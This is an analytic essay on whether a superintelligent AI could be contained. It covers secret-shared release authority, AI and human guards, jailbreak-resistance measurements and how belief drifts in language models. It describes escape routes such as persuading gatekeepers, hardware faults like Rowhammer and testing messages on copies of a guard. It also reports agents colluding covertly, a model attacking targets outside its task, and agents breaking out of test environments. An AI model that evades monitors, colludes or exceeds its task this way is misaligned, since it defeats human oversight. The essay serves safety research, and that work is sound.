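Most encryption uses a short key over and over. All but very short messages usually make sense under only one key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key. The encryption's security rests on the assumption that finding the key would take too long. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use, so a more capable mind might find a shortcut.

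AI systems have begun to find flaws in cryptographic schemes and in standard assumptions of computer science. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack didn't affect any system in use. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had based many results on this assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

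Neither discovery broke anything in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still has to try every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The most important case so far concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. To save space and time, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits this structure.

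The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. As a rough illustration, 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴ when *n* is 1,024, while *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* is only 2¹⁰⁰. Doubling *n* squares the first number but multiplies the second by only about two million. A designer who enlarged the problem to stay ahead of attackers would gain much less than expected.

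At the sizes people use, however, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already too slow to be practical. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of 21 cryptographers estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number. The speed-up also applies as each component grows, whereas the standards gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size.

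The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether it will become practical. It recommends continuing to move to the new standards, choosing their highest security levels, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, and that the US standards agency has already chosen a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

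The model found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure, and its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that systems based on these lattices are secure.

The episode gives some support to both sides of the containment question. An AI well short of superintelligence found a weakness that human cryptographers had missed, so a cipher's record against people is a poor guide to how it would hold up against a much more capable mind. But the weakness left a very large security margin, and defenders had replacements ready. They also had time to respond because Anthropic shared its drafts with cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication, whereas a hostile system that found a practical attack would presumably keep it secret.

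### Proving that a wall is sound

Software has traditionally been the weakest part of any enclosure, but keepers could formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that the program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, rather than testing a sample. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for containing a superintelligence because it works only on restricted kinds of program, and a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. That objection applies to verifying the AI itself. The enclosure's program, which passes messages through a single channel, can be small and fixed however complicated the mind on the other side is.

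Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

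The people overseeing an AI don't have to trust it to accept a formal proof it writes, because a much simpler program can check every step. The check should fail if the proof has a flaw, even one on page 400 that a human reader would miss. Formal proof is one of the few kinds of evidence that doesn't get weaker as the capability gap between humans and the AI grows.

People still have to decide what to prove. One of the October proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. It also doesn't show that the library does what its users want, because a program can be free of memory errors and still send a secret to the wrong person. Yampolskiy cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned that he had only proved some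 code correct, not tried it.

Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as specified. In some memory chips, reading one row of cells repeatedly and quickly can flip bits in the next row. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of computers without relying on a software bug. A superintelligence would have good reason to look for similar effects, and no proof about the software would reveal them.

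### Sharing the authority to release

A proof about software can't cover a gatekeeper who can open the box. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect that even a superintelligence couldn't be sure of persuading someone to let it out, and that trying would be risky because a failed attempt might expose it. They propose making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by dividing a secret among them.

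Dividing a secret among several people can be as secure as a one-time pad. Suppose one digit of a release code is 7. A laboratory picks three digits at random, say 3, 9 and 1, and gives one to each of three gatekeepers. It gives a fourth gatekeeper 4, because 3 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 17, which ends in 7. Anyone who knows only three of the shares knows nothing about the digit, since the missing share could be anything from 0 to 9. A system therefore needs the shares of all four gatekeepers to work out the digit, however intelligent it is.

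If each of the four has an independent 20% chance of yielding to an unsafe system, the chance that they all yield is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or 1 in 625. That still isn't good enough at the stakes used above, which allow about 1 in 2,300. A fifth gatekeeper would lower the chance to 1 in 3,125.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the system finds a message that works on everyone. The chance that all four yield becomes

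0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.05

which is about 32 times as high. Extra gatekeepers barely help any more, because ten of them would still all yield about 5% of the time. The laboratory would do far better to reduce the shared risk from 5% to 1% than to double its staff.

Nobody knows how likely one message is to persuade several people at once. It might not take a mysterious jailbreak, since four people with the same employer and training may all accept the same false claim about a rival laboratory, or all want the same cure. To reduce the risk, the laboratory running the AI could choose people from different organisations, keep them from discussing the decision with one another, and show some of them only independent test results. Researchers could estimate how much this helps by trying the same messages on many groups and checking whether people yield together more often than chance would predict.

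Sharing authority also has drawbacks. If each gatekeeper recognises a safe system 90% of the time and the judgements are independent, all four will approve a safe system only about 66% of the time. One stubborn gatekeeper can block every release. A lost share would also block release, so a laboratory might let any three of the four act together. If each gatekeeper independently has a 20% chance of yielding, the chance that at least three yield is 2.72%, 17 times the chance that all four do.

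### Delay and detection

Critics of the RAND hypothesis say that the safeguards it relies on have already failed against humans. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no connection to the internet. Someone who can manipulate people can get them to carry information out of a shielded room or hand over a key, and even a narrow channel may let enough information through. The critics see no reason to expect a superintelligence to be worse than humans at getting past these safeguards.

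The critics also doubt that there will be enough time. RAND's approach requires engineers to evaluate security repeatedly, which could take years, while AI might improve much faster. Protecting a whole society would mean securing weapons, water, power stations and much else, and few governments are yet worried enough to try. The critics do think that requiring several people to act together is one of the stronger proposals.

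Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defense to make an attack take more time, computing power or energy, and to make it more likely that someone notices. They don't aim to make a system invulnerable. By that standard, Stuxnet counts less against layered defenses, but it is still worrying because investigators found it in 2010, only after it had damaged its target.

Detection might help when gatekeepers share authority. Suppose a system tries to persuade all four gatekeepers, each has an independent 20% chance of yielding, and those who resist report the attempt half the time. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. It would be lower if the system could tell in advance who was likely to report it.

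A narrow channel can also impose a long delay. At 1,000 characters a second, a system whose software fills a terabyte would need about 32 years to copy itself out. But it might not have to copy itself, because a few pages of instructions that someone outside carries out could be enough. This is why the critics have little confidence in bandwidth limits.

How much a delay helps the keepers depends on who can use the time better. A mind that thinks a million times as fast as they do gets more than 2,700 years of thought out of each day they gain. That extra thought wouldn't help it break a one-time pad, because the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message's content, but it could be decisive against a cipher whose security depends on an assumption. To use the time, the keepers have to notice the warning and act on it, which OpenAI's staff didn't do in time in 2026.

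## Whether jailbreaks still exist when the guard is also more than human

Yudkowsky's Person2 based the case against containment on human weakness, which leaves open what would happen if the guard were also more than human. A laboratory able to build a transhuman mind might also be able to use an enhanced person or another AI as the guard. How much this would help depends on whether jailbreaks work because the speaker is far more capable than the guard or because the guard has flaws that anyone who found them could exploit.

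### Capability gaps and flaws

Under the standard chess rating formula, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, and that would not change if both improved by 1,000 points. If persuasion works like this, a better guard helps only until the contained system improves by the same amount.

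Draughts is more like noughts and crosses, in that a player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved this in 2007, and their program Chinook plays well enough to do it, even though it can only play draughts.

A weaker player can also beat a stronger one in some games. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat their program. It had learned to create positions that KataGo misjudged, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that were trained further against the attack.

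These cases suggest splitting the chance of a jailbreak into two parts. Let *F* be the probability that the guard has a flaw the speaker could exploit through the channel in the time available, and let *S* be the probability that the speaker finds it if it exists. The chance of a jailbreak is then

*F* × *S*

A wider capability gap raises only *S*, the chance that the mind finds winning words if they exist, and not *F*, the chance that they exist. If *F* is 2%, even a superintelligence succeeds at most 2% of the time. A mediocre speaker who finds one flaw in ten would succeed 10% of the time against a guard who certainly has one. Person2 in effect assumes that *F* is close to 1 for humans, which implies nothing about *F* for an enhanced person or an AI.

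*F* is zero for a program that always prints "no", but that program is useless as a judge. A guard that sometimes approves a release has to evaluate reasons, and no finite mind can evaluate every possible argument correctly. The guard could still make only safe mistakes by refusing whenever it can't check something. A program that checks formal proofs works this way. It rejects many true claims because nobody has given it a complete proof, but it doesn't accept a false proof, however eloquent.

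Every finite mind makes errors, but a prisoner may not be able to exploit them. A proof checker understands very little, but it has many fewer ways of going wrong than a guard that can follow a conversation, weigh evidence about motives and notice a trick. Nobody knows how to prove that such a guard has no exploitable flaw, and nobody has proved that it must have one.

Greater ability should at least help a guard weigh honest evidence. A more capable guard would come closer to updating its beliefs correctly, and no speaker can often persuade a correct updater of a falsehood. It might also spot a mistake on page 400 of a safety proof. But it might have new blind spots, as the Go program KataGo did.

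### Enhanced people as guards

Leitl's quarantine for AI experiments was one of several precautions he proposed. Samantha Atkins (2002) quoted them and answered each one on the Extropians mailing list. (She is not the Brian Atkins who described the sealed room in 1998.) Leitl wanted nobody to make an AI smarter than a chimp or a dog until people were ready. In the meantime, he would track AI researchers and sales of computer clusters, pay hackers to find holes in the networks, and put more money into uploading. The first few uploads would act as regulators while as many other people as possible were uploaded. Once those people were "hardened maximally", everyone could drop the restrictions.

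Atkins called the quarantine "Really insufficient". She agreed that people should try to be secure, but thought they should never expect to stay secure indefinitely. She asked whether the growing speed and complexity of change would kill people before they were "ready". She rejected the tracking outright because she valued freedom more. She thought uploading might be impossible without the help of AI, and that minds built for bodies might not make very healthy uploads. She preferred to strengthen people where they were, through augmentation, closer links with computers and medical nanotechnology, and expected this to be much faster.

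Leitl answered the same morning that he only wanted to reduce the number of places where a dangerous mind could get started during the transition. He pointed out that augmentation in 2002 meant wearable computers, and that implants would have to wait for medical nanotechnology, which he considered hard. He described uploading as a large effort but "very conventional research" that needed no superhuman intelligence. He concluded that he and Atkins didn't really disagree.

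They both wanted better guards but disagreed about how to get them and what to do in the meantime. Leitl's plan depends on the guards arriving before the AI they would contain. In 2002 nobody could say whether that would happen. Since then AI has gone from well below the level of Leitl's chimp to solving famous problems in mathematics, while nobody has uploaded a person.

Speed would be one clear advantage of using uploads as guards. Vinge's prisoners had a year to think for every half-minute of their masters' time, and a guard running at the prisoners' speed would have just as long to think as they did. But speed alone would not improve the guard's judgment. At a million times human speed, an hour of flattery would take about four milliseconds, and a guard who would have given in to it at human speed would still give in.

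A society of uploads might also have fewer independent guards than it seemed to. If a thousand guards are copies of one person, a message that works on one will probably work on the rest. Copying also lets a prisoner start again after a failed attempt, which isn't possible with a human guard. Suppose each message has a one-in-10,000 chance of working. Someone who tries 10,000 different messages on a copy of the guard, resetting it after each failure, has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, which they can then use on the original. The laboratory would therefore have to protect the guard's files as carefully as the lock.

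### AI as the guard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, but not obviously true, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from being in a position to take over. He worries most that a superintelligence could find plans that humans wouldn't think of, including some they couldn't detect until it was too late. He is therefore quite pessimistic about people restraining a full superintelligence with help only from much weaker AIs. But he thinks researchers have paid too little attention to restricting what AIs can do, especially AIs around human level.

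AI guards could also check many more actions than people can. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system needs five bad actions to escape, and its overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. An AI guard might be cheap enough to run on every action. If it caught 90% of the bad ones, and its misses were independent, all five would get past it only once in 100,000 attempts. A capable prisoner would try to find one kind of action that the guard always overlooks and use it five times, so that the misses would not be independent.

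Developers already rely on AI guards for more ordinary purposes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup in which a language model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that harmful actions can be blocked in time. UK AISI, where the researchers work, has tracked how easy it is to catch new models misbehaving. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Monitors are also easy to overrate. A case study that UK AISI published in November 2026 found that the choice of attacks in a test can make its results misleading.

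If only a superintelligence can contain another superintelligence, and the two could take over by cooperating, the guard gives the prisoner another possible way out. The guard could help just by approving an action it knows is part of an escape, or by leaving a security hole out of its report.

AI agents have already cooperated in ways that nobody intended. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe covert cooperation among OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were copies of the same models working on similar tests, so they had more reason to cooperate than a guard and its prisoner would. Even so, some of them refused to take part. A laboratory could make cooperation between guard and prisoner less likely by building the guard from a different model with different training, and by letting the two exchange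 only what they need to.

A guard's loyalty can matter more than its resistance to persuasion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI guard has a 1% chance of falling for a jailbreak and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of willingly helping the prisoner anyway. It would fail 10.9% of the time, and making it immune to jailbreaks would lower that only to 10%. The AI guard would still be better than a human who gives in 20% of the time. If release needed the approval of both, and their failures were independent, the combined risk would be about 2.2%.

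A model can become harder to jailbreak without becoming more likely to stay within its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That same month, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another AI simulated everything in these tests, and the testers had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the results show what Astra would attempt, not whether it would succeed. Still, a greater willingness to exceed its instructions would be a flaw in a guard, even one that is harder to jailbreak.

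### Chatbots as gatekeepers

The best evidence on how well AI guards resist persuasion comes from chatbots, which act as guards whenever a user tries to jailbreak them.

UK AISI measures a chatbot's defences by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of forbidden requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found one in every system they had tested by late 2025. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. But universal jailbreaks were getting harder to find. Testers broke one system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

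Newer models can still be jailbroken, though not easily. The technology site The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in tests of malicious hacking requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and expected to find more after OpenAI had dealt with those.

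Results of seven hours in one test and six in a later one don't necessarily show a lack of progress, because the subjects were different and the attackers were also improving. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Xander Davies, who works on these tests there, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every time defenders made progress, attackers had responded with something more sophisticated. He thought the field was a long way from solving the problem against determined attackers.

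In some of these tests, the guard had more expertise than its attackers. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, but testers could still get them to break their rules about biology. So a speaker doesn't have to be more capable than the guard to jailbreak it, even on the subject they are discussing. This fits an explanation in which jailbreaks exploit flaws in the guard better than one in which they depend on a capability gap, and it suggests that being clever wouldn't be enough to make a guard safe.

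Chatbots have a harder job than a gatekeeper in a laboratory. They have to be useful to millions of strangers, most of whom want something harmless, and they often have no record that the same person tried something similar yesterday. A guard with only one decision to make could be much stricter.

### Changing a model's mind

An AI guard can be influenced without a jailbreak. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary discussion changes what models say and do. The researchers asked a model for its position on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, had it talk for ten rounds with another model that disagreed, and then asked the original questions again. In some conversations the two models debated, and in others one tried to persuade the other. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available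 action implied a position, to see whether their behaviour changed too.

The table shows how often the models switched sides.

| Model | Statements, after debate | Actions, after debate | Statements, after persuasion | Actions, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
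| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

These are large changes for models that are supposed to have settled principles, but they aren't a jailbreak rate. The researchers chose safety questions on which one model was willing to help and the other refused, so some of the models that switched may have become more cautious. Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument may also be reasonable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing about the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 434*, hoped that research of this kind would eventually show whether models change their beliefs for good reasons or "because of hacks". An honest release differs from a jailbreak in the same way, and these figures don't show which of the two occurred.

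A guard's actions matter more than its statements. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position only about a quarter of the time but changed its actions in about four cases out of ten, so a laboratory that judged this guard's resolve by questioning it would overestimate it. Similarly, in the persuasion trials on people, changes in opinion did not predict who would sign a petition.

Stated positions moved mostly within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. Restarting an AI guard every few exchanges would therefore limit how far a speaker could push it, but would also erase its memory of any lies it had detected.

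Models' views can drift without anyone trying to persuade them. In another part of the study, Geng and colleagues had models read up to 80,000 words by political writers and thinkers before answering questions about issues such as gun control. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. An AI guard that reads a prisoner's useful reports all day is in a somewhat similar position, even if none of the reports mentions release.

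When another model tried to persuade them, GPT-5, the most capable of the four models, changed its statements about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from the same company. In the reading experiments, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 shifted less, which the researchers attribute to a limited ability to learn from long texts. This resembles the older people whose cognitive decline protected them from scams they couldn't follow. But Claude 4 Sonnet was also hard to persuade in conversation, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

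### Smarter models or added safeguards

When Davies began working on jailbreaks, some researchers thought that somewhat smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving out harmful information. AISI and the security company Gray Swan tested this idea by comparing models' resistance to attacks in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be a little more resistant, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

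That weak relationship would not produce the roughly fortyfold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. Davies attributes the increase to investment, for example in separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and flag harmful exchanges. His team could need five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse and 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful subjects. The developer's extra work on biology explains that difference much better than the model's intelligence, which was the same in both cases.

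F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a security index from another company, shows a similar pattern. In the August scores, Claude Fable 5 received 98.0 for resistance to attack and Claude Haiku 4.5 received 97.4, although their average capability scores were 59.9% and 23.7%. Claude Opus 5 was close to Fable in capability but scored 94.7 for resistance, lower than Haiku.

Models differ more widely in how much it costs to jailbreak them. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It attributes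 their resistance to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences.

The $14,000 figure offers limited reassurance, because AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release. FAR.AI says its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that a skilled attacker found about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. $14,000 worth of effort would be trivial for a contained superintelligence.

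Training the model itself can also help. On OpenAI's own tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company credits new training techniques. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, but repeated attempts would undo much of that gain if they were independent. An attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

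As Clark explains it, Google DeepMind has tried training models to respond in the same way to a plain request and to a version padded with flattery or material meant to work as a jailbreak. This made the models much harder to jailbreak while mostly preserving their answers to harmless questions. The equivalent for a gatekeeper would be to reach the same decision with or without the pleading. But someone still has to decide which parts of a message are padding, and a superintelligence's padding may be hard to tell apart from its argument.

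Capability can still help the defence. OpenAI used automated attacks to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before release, and better models should be better at finding them. But UK AISI points out that a capable model can be easier to attack when its monitor is weaker, if the model understands messages that the monitor doesn't. People or machines would probably have to harden a superhuman guard deliberately, as with today's chatbots, and they would need to be able to find its flaws before the model it guards does.

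### Trust instead of containment

If developers could show that a superintelligent guard was trustworthy, they could perhaps build the contained system in the same way and do without the guard. But a guard may still be useful because it may be easier to make trustworthy. It makes only one kind of decision, and developers could train and test it for that alone, while people want the contained system to do things as different as inventing drugs and proving theorems.

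Containment also doesn't become pointless as soon as a system is probably safe. Take the earlier stakes, with a benefit of 1 from freeing a safe system and a harm of 999 from freeing an unsafe one. Suppose that keeping the system contained costs 0.3 in lost usefulness and that the box would hold an unsafe system only one time in ten. With probability *p* that the system is safe, containment is worth its cost as long as

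(1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 999 > 0.3

which is true until *p* reaches about 99.7%. A poor box is worth having for quite a long time, provided that it doesn't make its owners careless.

Nobody can give that degree of assurance about today's most capable systems. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that alignment "is not solved" and that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. Legislators also still consider containment relevant. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "enforceable containment" among the gaps in how governments regulate AI. The committee thought that public trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

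A developer might also have to give up containment because of its obligations to the AI. Billy Brown expected an AI to argue that it was a person. If it were, a box would be a prison, even if the AI posed some risk. Legal personhood need not include a right to leave the box, and none of the kinds of AI personhood that Clark lists does. Clark describes a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto to treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. Some AIs might own property and make contracts, and a court could order the "arrest" of an AI's software, much as courts already seize ships.
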